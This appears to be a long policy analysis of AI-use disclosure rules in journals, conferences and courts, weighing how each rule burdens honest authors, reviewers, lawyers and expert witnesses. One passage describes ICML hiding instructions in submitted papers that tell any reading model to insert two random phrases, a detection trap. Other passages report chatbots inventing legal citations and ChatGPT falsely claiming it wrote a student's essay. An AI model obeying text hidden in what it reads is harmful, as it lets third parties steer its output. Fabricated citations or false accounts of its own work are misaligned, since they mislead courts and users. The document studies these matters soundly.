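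Nobody seems to have tested random audits of AI use. The nearest evidence is discouraging. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), writers warned that software would scan their text relied on a chatbot about as heavily as unwarned writers.

Interviewing authors about their work tests whether they understand it. Someone who has carefully studied an AI's proof could pass, and an honest author who is nervous or speaks English poorly could fail. In a large team, the person answering may not have done the part in question. An interview takes an expert's time but doesn't require authors to share drafts. It suits a journal that mainly wants someone to take responsibility for the paper, but is much less useful for finding out whether a model wrote it.

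### Wrongful accusation

Authors who declare that they used no AI usually can't prove it, so stricter checking can harm people who are telling the truth. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that nobody can check an AI detector's verdict against a matching source, as they can with a plagiarism checker's. It also mentions anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI. Language models can give reasons for their verdicts, but plausible reasons can be wrong. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date in a text as evidence that the text predated AI writing. When it did this with texts that a model had written from human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

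Some accusers use much worse methods. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) quotes a student whose teacher asked ChatGPT whether it had written an essay, and it said yes. Other students feared being falsely flagged, though nobody had accused them. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that some professional writers say editors' detectors have falsely flagged their work.

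Readers suspect some writers of using AI more than others. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman showed people press releases by fictional freelancers with different names and photos. Participants thought the text was AI-generated in 42% of cases when the writer appeared to be a man and 35% when the writer appeared to be a woman. The rates were also 42% for East Asian freelancers and 35% for White American ones, but that difference was not significant once the analysis included writing style. The researchers found no significant difference between Black and White freelancers.

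The freelancers whom participants most suspected of using AI scored about 40 out of 100 for likelihood of being hired, compared with about 75 for those they least suspected. Weak writing may explain some of that gap, because it both looks like AI writing and makes employers less likely to hire.

Without detectors, readers would still wrongly suspect some writers of using AI. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays. Of the essays the officers leaned towards calling AI, GPTZero had classed about a third as human. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and GPTZero's classification. An accurate detector might have protected some of those applicants.

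Concrete traces are better grounds for suspicion than style. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* distinguishes book reviewers who use "AI-generated" to complain about shallow writing from those who independently point to the same evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text.

Checking a text for AI use can also threaten anonymity. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 could name the reviewer in 55% of 15,136 anonymous ICML reviews whose authorship had never been public. An editor who gives a model an anonymous text to check may therefore learn who wrote it.

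### Claims that can be checked today

Authors can provide logs as evidence that they used AI, but they have no equivalent evidence that they didn't. The table shows how this applies to common claims in AI-use statements.

| Claim | Available check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote none of the text | A good detector can cast strong doubt on this if much of the text is undisguised AI prose | Nothing can confirm it |
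| AI only polished the text | Earlier drafts, if the author kept them | Detectors can't reliably separate polishing from drafting |
| The AI was a particular model | Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models | It named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026 |
| AI did, or did not, write the code or analyse the data | Logs and version histories, if the author supplies them | Rerunning the code tests the results but doesn't show who wrote it |
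| AI contributed no ideas | None that is reliable for research | Success with stories may not carry over |
| The authors checked everything | Invented references or an inability to explain the work can count against this | A good explanation doesn't prove that they checked before submitting |

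## Disclosure rules in journals and conferences

Journals and conferences can check very little of what authors tell them about AI use. But they control how the question is worded, who reads the answer, and when they read it. These choices affect how much an honest author stands to lose.

The next table compares four current rules. The computing society ACM has the broadest, which *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) paraphrases. JAMA's rules date from August 2026, and RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) summarises them. ICLR wrote its rule for the 2027 conference. Scholastica's *New Law Review AI Disclosure Feature* announced the fourth, a shared form that American law reviews can adopt from early 2027.

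| Rule | Operative words | Who sees the answer, and when |
|---|---|---|
| ACM: any use | Authors must "fully disclose such use" | Anyone who reads the acknowledgements, where ACM recommends putting it |
| JAMA: depends on the task | Help with preparing a manuscript is "permitted with disclosure" | Editors at submission, and later anyone who reads the acknowledgements |
| ICLR: a section in every paper | Authors must "explicitly state how they used LLMs" | Reviewers while they score the paper, and the public |
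| Law reviews: a shared form | Authors must report AI use in "writing, arranging, or editing any portion", except basic copyediting | Editors while they choose articles |

### A duty to disclose any use

A rule that requires authors to disclose every use of AI spares them from deciding which uses matter. But a conscientious author who lists every small task may look more dependent on AI than a colleague who did the same things and mentions only one. And because authors who didn't use AI don't have to say so, those who did can hide it by saying nothing.

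Many authors would break such a rule by accident. Ahmetoglu and colleagues held workshops with 11 academics, eight of whom had never written an AI-use statement. One, a professor of sports and health, said it "would never cross my mind" to declare help with language, then remembered asking AI for catchier titles. Others worried that a statement about improving grammar could hide much heavier use of AI. Ahmetoglu and colleagues found only two AI-use statements in 100 recent papers from selective journals, and one of them said the authors had used no AI.

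### Thresholds by task

Oxford University Press revised its guidelines in September 2026. According to Heaton, it now expects book and article authors to be open about "any significant use of AI tools". Authors no longer have to report trivial help, but they decide what is significant. An author who fears a penalty therefore has a reason to treat more uses as insignificant.

JAMA's guidance is much more specific. In RheumNow's summary, it divides AI use into four groups.

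- Authors need not disclose grammar and spelling checks.
- They must use the acknowledgements to disclose help with preparing the manuscript, searching the literature or translating.
- They must describe AI used for the research itself in the methods section, and AI-made charts of the results in the figure legend.
- They may not use AI to generate or format references, to draft opinion pieces or letters, or to answer reviewers. They also may not submit clinical images that AI created or altered, unless this was part of the disclosed research methods.

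An acknowledgement must give the software's name, version and maker, the dates of use, and how and where the authors applied it.

Authors are less likely to misunderstand this list than the word "significant", and it removes the penalty for the smallest uses. But it treats people who write in a second language unevenly. An author who drafts in rough English and has a model correct the grammar doesn't have to disclose it, while one who drafts in Japanese and has a model translate the paper does.

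The bans create the strongest reason to hide AI use, because admitting a banned use presumably means rejection. This hardly matters for references, since an editor can look up a citation and reject a false one without knowing where it came from. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes the same principle from the guidance, that authors are responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, whether or not they used AI. Opinion pieces are harder to check, because an editor can run a detector on the prose but can't tell whether the author took the argument from a chatbot.

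The *European Journal of International Law* adopted an even stricter test in July 2026. It requires an intellectual contribution from the authors that "clearly outweighs the contribution of Gen AI", and a paper fails if a human who had done the AI's share would deserve co-authorship. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Generating the New World* (2026), Akira Kato objects that legal scholars don't agree on when a research assistant deserves co-authorship, so an outsider can hardly apply the test to a machine. The journal also requires disclosure and may impose severe sanctions. An author's honest account may then be the main evidence against the paper, which gives the author good reason to understate the AI's share.

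### A section in every paper

For its 2026 conference, ICLR told authors and reviewers that if they used a language model, "they must disclose this". A paper with a disclosure therefore stood out from one without. For 2027, ICLR requires every paper to have a section on AI use, so a reviewer learns nothing from its presence. The section doesn't count towards the page limit, so authors can answer fully without losing space for the rest of the paper. They also answer some of the same questions in the submission form.

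The content of the section can still count against a paper, because reviewers read it while scoring. Some of Leysen and colleagues' AI reviewers gave lower ratings when an agent had run the experiments, though not for smaller uses. ICLR's design therefore protects authors who used AI modestly but does little for those who relied on it heavily. Heavy users can still understate the AI's role without lying outright.

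ICLR includes a sample disclosure in its paper template to show authors how much detail to give, and tells them they needn't follow it exactly. The sample should help people who don't know what to write, though it also offers safe wording to anyone who would rather not say much.

### A shared form for law reviews

Authors of law articles often submit to many journals at once, and each journal may have its own rules on AI. Scholastica, a company that runs a submission system for law reviews, based its common form on the overlap between their existing requirements. Authors must report AI use in four areas:

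- developing ideas or arguments, including research and brainstorming
- substantial writing, arranging or editing
- generating, formatting or summarizing citations and quotations
- analysing data, translating sources, or making figures and images

For each use of AI, authors name the tool, explain what it did, and describe how they "verified and built on the output". The last requirement is unusual and valuable because it lets honest authors show their care as well as their reliance on AI. Authors must also attest that they have checked every citation and that they take full responsibility for the article.

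Each participating journal has to publish which uses of AI it permits and prohibits, and authors see these policies before they submit. An honest author can then avoid journals that would reject the article for its AI use.

Two of the form's options put honest authors at a disadvantage. A law review that bans all AI use can have the system block authors who report any, and they must then remove that journal from their submission. An author who falsely denies using AI can keep the journal in the submission. Scholastica also lets journals require the prompts, inputs and outputs. If even one journal in a group submission requires them, an author who reports AI use must supply them to complete the submission, while an author who reports none presumably has nothing to supply. Requiring these records would make it harder to understate AI use, but it also makes disclosing AI use more work than denying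 it.

### A tool for writing the statement

Authors write vague statements partly because they are given only a blank box. DAISY, which Ahmetoglu and colleagues designed after their workshops, is a web form covering six activities: brainstorming, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and tables, and language editing. For each, the author picks a level of AI support from none to high and can add a short note. Other fields cover the tools, the data the author gave them, any safeguards, and how a person reviewed the output. The form turns the answers into a statement that the author can edit.

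For the evaluation, 31 academics each chose a paper they had helped write. They read a definition of a disclosure statement, wrote one without help, then filled in the form and edited the statement it produced. The lead researcher checked the statements for six items that publishers commonly want.

| Item | Written without help | Generated by DAISY |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI was for | 77% | 84% |
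| Name of the tool | 48% | 81% |
| Version of the tool | 19% | 42% |
| Where in the paper the authors used it | 16% | 81% |
| How much they used it | 13% | 74% |
| That the authors take responsibility | 16% | 81% |

With DAISY, the average statement grew from 260 to 388 characters and covered 4.4 of the six items instead of 1.9. Some of this improvement was bound to happen, because the form has a field for each item. Everyone also used DAISY second, after already thinking about the paper once. But although the definition they read at the start mentioned five of the six items, only the purpose appeared in more than half of the statements written without DAISY.

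The form also led authors to report uses they had forgotten or passed over. One participant first wrote that ChatGPT had helped with grammar. With DAISY, the same person reported that ChatGPT had also drafted or rewritten some of the text and worked on several figures or tables. An editor who compared the two statements might have suspected concealment, but the participant had nothing to gain from hiding these uses in a study.

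Participants rated their comfort with using their own statement in a real manuscript at 6.7 out of 10, and the edited DAISY version at 8.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fifteen preferred the edited version, nine their own and seven the automatic one. These ratings don't measure how reviewers react. A fuller statement might reassure reviewers by describing the checks, or it might give them more to object to. One participant feared that reviewers would read meaning into a word such as "few".

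Mathematicians can disclose AI use even more precisely with CTAN's *mathAIdisclose*, a free add-on for typesetting papers that links each disclosure to a particular theorem, lemma or definition. The mathematics blog from Washington University in St. Louis argues that a bare "we used AI" exposes authors to more suspicion than their use warrants, so precision may protect those whose use was minor.

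### Two policies for reviewers at ICML

Conferences face a similar problem with reviewers who use AI, and ICML has run a large experiment. It banned reviewers from using language models in 2025 and offered two policies for its main track in 2026. The conservative policy "strictly prohibited" using them, apart from incidental use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

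The organisers assigned these policies according to authors' and reviewers' preferences. For 29% of the 23,918 papers, the authors insisted on the conservative policy, which committed them to accept it when they reviewed other papers. The remaining authors allowed either policy. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the conservative policy, 34% preferred the permissive one and 50% accepted both. Each reviewer then followed a single policy for all the papers they reviewed.

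*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports an experiment in which the conference organisers randomized the policy for people who had accepted either one. They moved 1,686 papers to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one. The acceptance rate was 27.0% under the conservative policy and 26.5% under the permissive one, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy, and the area chairs who oversaw them rated them very slightly higher. A second comparison randomized the reviewers, and scores again hardly differed across 940 papers with reviews from both groups.

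Many reviewers broke the rules under both policies. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a use that it prohibited. They often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed. The organisers had excluded reviewers already caught breaking the rules, and those who answered may not be typical.

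The organisers caught far fewer. In each paper reviewed under the conservative policy, they hid instructions for any model that read it to include in its output two phrases chosen at random from about 170,000. The chance of one or more false matches among all 53,000 reviews was about 1 in 10,000. About 1.5% of the reviews contained both phrases. The conference found that 398 authors who were required to serve as reviewers had broken the policy, and it rejected 497 of their papers.

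This suggests a detection rate of around 7% when compared with the 22.5% who admitted using a model. The estimate is rough because one figure is for reviews and the other is for people. Rejecting a reviewer's own papers is a severe sanction, but most reviewers who broke the rule never faced it.

The ban changed behaviour somewhat. Among reviewers assigned a policy at random, the detector Pangram classed 48% of sampled reviews as human-written under the conservative policy and 35% under the permissive one. The rate was highest, at 59%, among reviewers who had asked for the conservative policy. Letting reviewers choose may improve compliance, though those who prefer a ban probably use AI less anyway. ICML didn't test a similar choice for authors.

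### The case against general disclosure

The *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* (JACC) doesn't require authors to disclose AI help with writing. Its editor-in-chief, Harlan Krumholz, defended this policy in a 2026 editorial, summarised in *The Responsibility of Authorship in the AI Era* (Cademartiri, 2026) and *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures* (Turner, 2026). Authors are responsible for what they publish, whatever tools they used. They must still report AI used for the research as a method.

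Cademartiri, a specialist in heart imaging, agrees, and thinks that separating minor editing from substantial rewriting is becoming almost impossible. He also argues that requiring a label would be unfair to non-native English speakers, who would have to label fluent prose that native speakers can write without help.

Turner requires his own students to state how they used AI, but he doubts the value of such statements. "Authors who follow the rules have to explain themselves", he writes, while a dishonest author can leave the disclosure box unticked. He also thinks nobody can enforce such rules. Reviewers may suspect that an author who declares no AI use is lying. Editors and reviewers have to check the evidence and references whatever the author declares.

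Turner is right that disclosure penalizes honest authors, and JACC's rule removes that unfairness for AI help with writing. Since no author has to report such help, those who don't mention it mislead nobody, and the rule treats honest and dishonest authors alike.

However, the rule does not change the harder cases. JACC's authors must still report an agent that ran their experiments, a kind of use that some AI reviewers penalized. An author who fears the reaction can leave the agent out of the methods section just as easily as out of a disclosure statement, so Turner's objection applies there too, although misdescribing one's methods is a more serious offence and more people may hesitate to do it.

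JACC still has to distinguish using AI for writing from using it for research. Turner describes uses ranging from fixing a typo, through shortening a sentence and reorganizing paragraphs, to suggesting an argument or generating the whole discussion. If a model suggested the main interpretation of the results, an author could call that either writing or research.

### Replies in favour of detailed disclosure

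Kretschmer wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed statements of AI use. His main evidence comes from serving on the committee for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference, which received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers he handled, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Half of those were easy to spot, but another received good scores from experts who had read the polished opening pages and not noticed that the later proofs had no substance.

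SODA already had a disclosure rule, but Kretschmer calls it vague and "effectively useless". Authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and few well-meaning authors gave enough detail to help. Referees would know where to look first if authors stated which proofs came from a model and who had checked them.

Such a statement would do little about the worst case Kretschmer describes, in which a submission's authors admitted they had never read it and were testing whether an AI-written paper could get past human referees. People running that test would have no reason to fill in a form honestly. Kretschmer doesn't claim that disclosure would solve everything, and his experience at SODA supports closer checks on papers at least as strongly as it supports longer statements.

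Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, makes a similar argument for the medical publisher JMIR. Reviewers have little time and can use it better if they know what the AI did, where it was used, and who verified the results. Leung also advises authors to disclose when in doubt, because an omission discovered later is harder to explain.

Leung compares AI disclosure with conflict-of-interest disclosure. That precedent is not encouraging, because John and colleagues' trial found that conflict declarations didn't change reviewers' ratings. A precise account of how authors used AI in the analysis should be more useful to reviewers, because it concerns the work they are assessing.

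The two sides disagree less about reproducibility than they seem to. Leung and JACC both say that the use of AI to generate, process or analyse data should be described in the methods section, not in a separate statement. Huiberts, in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, extends this to mathematics. Mathematicians never needed a methods section because they all worked in much the same way, but a proof found by a model comes from a new method. Huiberts wants a full section on how the authors used the model, which could easily fill a page. Saying only that a model proved three lemmas gives it credit without describing the method.

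Kretschmer raises the harder question of how much credit authors deserve for a paper that a model helped write or wrote entirely. A methods section would reveal a model's part in a proof or an analysis, but under JACC's rule a reader might never learn that a model had drafted the whole text. That omission matters much more to a hiring committee judging a candidate's writing than to a doctor deciding whether to rely on the results.

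The remaining disagreement is mostly about language help, and Krumholz has the better case on that point. A reviewer learns almost nothing about whether the results are right from a statement that AI corrected the English, but an honest author takes a risk by including one.

### Public submissions and explanation videos

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 that rely less on what authors say about their AI use. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

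A video tests whether an author understands the paper, and it doesn't rely on the author being honest about how they wrote it. An author who used AI heavily and then mastered the paper would gain nothing on this test by hiding that use. The people who sent SODA a paper they had never read would at least have had to learn enough to present it, though a model could write their script. Viewers of a recording also can't ask follow-up questions, as they could in an interview.

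Public submissions put authors' reputations at stake even if the conference rejects the paper, which should discourage careless work whether or not AI was involved. However, the loss of anonymity may favour well-known authors, and competitors can see unfinished ideas.

Despite the new rules, STOC's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 papers in November 2026, about twice as many as at each of the previous two conferences. There might have been even more without the rules, and their effect on quality will be clearer after the reviews.

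ICLR reviewers file an initial self-report, which they may not write with AI. If the final review differs substantially from it, the conference can treat the mismatch as misrepresentation, and the penalties include rejecting all of the reviewer's own papers. A reviewer could also have changed their mind for good reasons, so someone has to read both documents before drawing a conclusion.

### Hiding statements until after the decision

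A journal could also keep the AI-use statement but withhold it from the people who score the paper.

1. The author answers questions about AI use at submission, and the system locks the answers.
2. Reviewers score the paper without seeing them.
3. The editor makes a provisional decision, then reads the answers and reverses it only if they reveal a breach of the rules.
4. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the statement with it.

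If reviewers don't see the disclosure statement, they can't mark a paper down for it, so an author who used AI within the rules would gain little during review by hiding that use. Wiley already keeps the statement from reviewers by putting it in the cover letter, although its editors can read it before they decide. ICLR could withhold the statement from reviewers without designing a new form, since it already collects some of the information separately from the paper. Scholastica advises law reviews to wait until after acceptance to request a statement in the article itself. This saves authors some formatting but doesn't protect them, because the editors have already seen their answers about AI use.

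Matsubara's simpler proposal is for journals to state that using AI, or not using it, does not affect acceptance as long as authors follow the guidelines and report it accurately. Such a promise is easy to make and might reassure authors, but it works only if reviewers can disregard the disclosures they have read.

Hiding the statement from reviewers has two serious limits. Reviewers still need to know if AI ran the experiments or found the proof, because they can't assess a method they don't know about. This means hiding protects authors who used AI for writing or background reading, but not those who used it for the research itself, who probably face the largest penalty. It also only delays the reaction of other readers. A hiring committee will see the statement in print and may think less of the author then.

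For AI used in the research, a journal could separate the two judgements instead. Reviewers would first score a version of the paper that describes the methods but, where possible, leaves out the AI's role. They would then read the full account and could change the score if they gave a reason. Editors could see how much each reviewer lowered the score for AI use, and whether the reason concerned the evidence or only the tool. Most of the AI reviewers in Leysen and colleagues' experiment penalized AI use less when they wrote a review before giving a rating, which slightly supports having reviewers commit to an assessment first.

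The benefit for human reviewers is still a guess. A test would have to vary whether they see the statement, and Leysen and colleagues knew of no experiment that had done this with human reviewers of papers. A large conference could run one. With two groups the size of ICML's (1,686 and 15,191 papers) and scores that vary as much as they did there, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05 points on the six-point scale. Papers that used AI only for language help would dilute any effect, so the organisers would also need a separate comparison of papers in which AI did part of the research. That comparison would include fewer papers and be less precise.

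## Disclosure rules in courts

Courts have less need than journals to ask how a document was written, because a named lawyer usually answers for it and an opponent has good reason to look for mistakes. Some courts require AI-use statements anyway. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council (CJC), which advises on the civil courts, recommended in October 2026 that declarations about AI be required from witnesses and experts, but not from lawyers for their written arguments.

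### Responsibility, opposition and privilege

English lawyers must not mislead the court or advance arguments that have no proper basis. According to the Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a court can publicly rebuke a lawyer who presents false information, make them pay costs, strike out the case, refer them to a regulator or the police, or start contempt proceedings. A lawyer who relies on an invented case breaches the same duties whether or not AI invented it.

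Authors accept responsibility for their papers too, but journals rely on unpaid reviewers with little time to check them. In court, the other side's lawyers are paid to find false citations and gain from pointing them out.

Unlike authors, lawyers also have legal privilege, which protects their confidential communications with clients about legal advice and much of what each side produces to prepare for litigation. A lawyer might ask a model to find the weakest points in a client's case and then draft an argument that avoids them. Disclosing that AI helped with the argument reveals very little, but handing over the prompts could reveal the whole strategy. A court therefore can't demand process records from lawyers as freely as a journal can from authors.

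### From invented citations to certificates

American judges began asking about AI because lawyers were citing cases that didn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 for filing cases ChatGPT had invented and then standing by them. A few weeks earlier, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, had ordered lawyers to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of their filings or that a person would check whatever it drafted against traditional legal sources. Other judges issued their own standing orders, which apply to every case the issuing judge hears.

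The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar certificate in November 2023. After reading public comments, it decided in June 2024 not to adopt one. It reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings, and that using AI would not excuse failing to do so.

The Northern District of Texas, a trial court within the same circuit, soon chose differently. Under its September 2024 rules, which the Civil Justice Council quotes, a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on its first page, and the judge can ask which parts were prepared that way. In Pennsylvania, Magistrate Judge José Arteaga's May 2025 order requires disclosure too, along with the name of the tool, an account of how it was used, and a certificate that every citation is accurate. The duty to disclose AI use in an American court therefore still depends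 on the court and often on the judge.

Starr's certificate doesn't penalize honest lawyers if they can sign one sentence stating that either AI drafted nothing or a person checked what it drafted. The judge then gets a promise of accuracy without learning who used AI. A first-page notice can penalize honest lawyers because it tells the judge and the opponent about the AI before they have read any of the argument. It also doesn't make the citations more accurate.

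### Canada's general duty

The Federal Court of Canada, which hears many immigration and intellectual property cases, has required declarations of AI use since December 2023. Under its revised notice of May 2024, if a document prepared for litigation contains AI-generated content, lawyers and people representing themselves must declare this in the first paragraph. They don't need to declare AI use if the AI only suggested changes to text that a person had written.

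The court also promises not to draw an adverse inference from a declaration alone. Matsubara proposed a similar promise for journals. Such a promise should be more credible from a court, because the judges who make it also decide the cases, whereas a journal's editors would be promising on behalf of outside reviewers.

Two decisions from 2025 show how undeclared AI use comes to light. In *Hussein v. Canada*, an immigration lawyer relied on an AI research tool without declaring it and cited cases that didn't exist. The court ordered the lawyer to pay costs personally. In *Lloyd's Register Canada v. Choi*, the same court removed a self-represented litigant's motion papers from the file for similar reasons.

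In both cases, false citations revealed the use of AI. Courts probably detect almost no one who uses AI, checks every citation and declares nothing. The duty to declare therefore seems mainly to add a second charge against people who are already in trouble for inaccuracy. For everyone else, the court has to rely on their honesty and on its promise not to hold a declaration against them.

### Lawyers' documents in England and Wales

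The Civil Justice Council set up a working group in 2025 to consider whether the courts needed rules on lawyers' use of AI. Lord Justice Birss chaired the group, and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith was deputy chair. Its members included representatives of both barristers and solicitors, according to the council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. The group consulted on its interim report from February to April 2026 and published its final report on 29 October. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the final report makes 15 recommendations. They will take effect only if the committee that writes the civil procedure rules adopts them, mostly through a practice direction, a set of instructions that supplements those rules.

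The working group recommended no declaration of AI use for statements of case, which set out a claim or defence, or for skeleton arguments, which outline a side's legal case. The interim report had proposed that each document need only name the lawyer taking professional responsibility for it. Garfield Law, a regulated firm, already works this way. Its AI platform produces simple claims for court, and named solicitors remain accountable for them.

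The Civil Justice Council also gave practical reasons. AI is becoming so built into legal software that lawyers may soon find it hard to say when they have used it. A declaration could also prompt questions that delay the case, and naming the tool might suggest that the tool, not the lawyer, was responsible for the content. The final report rejected a general duty to name tools and recommended against making parties ask permission to use AI, as Carolino (2026) explains in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*.

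Most respondents to the consultation agreed. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, saw no need for new rules on these documents, because barristers must already follow their regulator's code of conduct. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, put more weight on openness. Its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, told New Law Journal that training and good governance had to work alongside "new rules on transparency".

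Official guidance from October 2025 advises judges that lawyers who use AI responsibly need not mention it, depending on the context, but that judges may need to ask a lawyer to confirm that they have checked a chatbot's research. Asking whether a lawyer checked the research is awkward only for a careless lawyer, whereas asking whether they used AI is equally awkward for a careful one.

### Witnesses of fact

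A witness of fact tells the court what they saw, heard or did. English rules already require a witness statement to be in the witness's own words where practicable, and stricter rules apply to trials in the business and property courts. Suppose a witness says, "I think the van was going quite fast", and a model changes this to "The van was travelling at excessive speed." An opponent can't look up the new sentence and find it false, but the edit has removed the uncertainty that the judge needed to decide how far to rely on the statement.

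The interim report proposed that the lawyer who prepared a trial statement should declare that AI had not generated its content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. Lawyers could still use AI to transcribe an interview. In the final version, the witness would instead declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the statement's substantive content, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts “should have to declare AI use”* (2026). The working group stressed that the result matters, not the tool. Lawyers who sign their own statements would be exempt unless they were giving evidence as witnesses of fact.

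The final version has the advantage of asking the witness, because a solicitor may not know what the witness typed into a chatbot at home. But the witness may not know what the solicitor's software did with the interview, so neither can vouch for the whole process alone.

Respondents disagreed about witness statements much more than about lawyers' arguments. Some feared that AI could reshape or embellish evidence without anyone noticing. Others opposed a declaration on AI use, including the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers. Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements “would reduce efficiency”* reports that the association argued a declaration would make lawyers less efficient and cause "satellite litigation", or side disputes about the declaration itself. The working group's summary of the responses noted that many of these concerns were not new to AI, but the group had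 yet to decide whether existing safeguards, such as cross-examination, were sufficient.

The word "influenced" makes such disputes more likely. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that it could cover even routine preparation and research. An employee might ask a chatbot what counts as unfair dismissal before writing a statement, and the answer might affect which events the employee mentions. A scrupulous witness could then hesitate to sign a declaration that a less scrupulous one would sign readily. The interim report's list of verbs was clearer, although "rephrasing" would have applied to a witness who only wanted help with grammar.

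The proposed declaration requires witnesses to state that AI was not used on the substance of their evidence, so a witness who let AI strengthen their account can't honestly sign it. If judges refuse to hear that witness's evidence, the rule rewards anyone who signs falsely. If they admit it and let the other side ask what the AI changed, the witness is penalized less for being honest. Lying is riskier in court than at a journal because a witness has to sign a statement of truth, a knowingly false one can be contempt of court, and the other side may question the witness under oath.

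### Experts

An expert witness gives the court an opinion on a specialist matter, such as why a bridge failed. The working group recommended that experts declare when AI has generated or influenced the substance of their reports, in enough detail for the court and the other side to test the evidence. Unlike a witness of fact, an expert may rely on material that AI produced, provided the expert's report explains it. The interim report also raised concerns about fairness between experts if one used AI without disclosing it.

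Its main example of the danger was *Kohls v. Ellison*, an American case about a law against political deepfakes. An expert on misinformation used AI to help draft a court declaration that cited articles that didn't exist, and the judge excluded it in January 2025. Disclosing the use of AI might have warned the other side to check the references, but checking them would have been enough to find the false ones even without the disclosure.

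In a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses by the training company Bond Solon, 20% said they had used AI in that role. Most of them had used it for research, according to Kennedys' *AI*, and some had used it to rephrase their writing or calculate results. The survey's explanation for the low figure was fear of "unintended criticism". That fear might also have led some respondents to understate their use in the survey. Specific guidance was wanted by 89% of respondents.

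More worryingly, 14% of the experts would accept work from a solicitor who insisted on giving them an AI-generated draft report. One expert had already received such a request. The Law Gazette reported that Mr Justice Waksman called the solicitor's conduct "a gross breach of duty". An expert who signs such a draft puts their name and qualifications to an opinion that neither they nor the solicitor formed.

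At Bond Solon's conference on 6 November 2026, a week after the final report came out, Mrs Justice Smith urged experts not to wait for the new rule. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that she advised them to check whether confidentiality or other rules prevent them from using AI on a case, and to discuss any intended use with their solicitors first. She expected the declaration to cover the method and why AI was appropriate for the task, and to name the tool only in exceptional cases. She saw the main risk as "the erosion of independent judgment", which checking the references can't reveal.

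### Whether cross-examination favours honesty

Experts who disclose AI use give the other side's lawyer something to ask about and may lose influence over the outcome. In *Cornwall Council v M*, a 2026 family case, a social worker instructed as an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to help produce assessments of a parent and possible carers. According to So, the judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give it considerable weight.

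That loss of weight may not be a disclosure penalty. A parenting assessment is useful because a professional has met the family and formed a judgement. If Copilot supplied part of that judgement, the evidence was worth less, whether or not the professional disclosed using it.

An expert who hides AI use by leaving it out of the report may also be asked about it directly under oath, and must then either admit the omission or lie again. Smith warned experts to expect searching questions if they did not properly disclose their use of AI. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *New Guidance for Expert Witnesses on AI*, cites the same risk as a reason to explain in the report any use that is more than very low risk.

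Cross-examination can also go badly for an expert who is open about using AI but kept no records. In the New York case *Matter of Weber*, an expert could not recall the prompts he had used, which undermined his evidence. The law firm Ashurst now advises solicitors to require experts to ask permission before using AI and to log how they use it. An expert with good logs can answer the obvious questions, so disclosure harms them less.

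Cross-examination is a weaker deterrent to hiding AI use when it is rare, and many civil cases settle before trial. Suppose one expert report in ten leads to cross-examination, and half of those cross-examinations reveal any hidden AI use. Hidden use is then detected 5% of the time. In a court that suspects nobody, an expert who doesn't mind lying would be better off disclosing only if exposure and sanctions together were more than 20 times as harmful as disclosure. Harm that large is quite plausible for someone who testifies for a living, since opponents can raise one damaging judgment in every later case, but less plausible for an expert who appears once.

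Cross-examination therefore increases the penalty experts face for honesty, but it increases the penalty for concealment by more, at least for those who testify regularly. Experiments on the general disclosure penalty are a poor guide to its size in court, because their participants mostly judged strangers from a few sentences. A judge hears both sides, can ask the expert to explain, and normally has to give reasons for the decision.

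### A stricter rule in New South Wales

The Supreme Court of New South Wales draws similar distinctions but restricts AI more, in a practice note that has applied since February 2025. The table compares the note with the English recommendations, using summaries by the Civil Justice Council and by the Expert Witness Institute (EWI).

| Document | New South Wales | England and Wales (recommended) |
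|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' written argument | If AI was used, the author must verify in the document that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant | No declaration |
| Witness statement | Must state that AI did not generate its content | Witness declares that AI did not generate or influence its substance |
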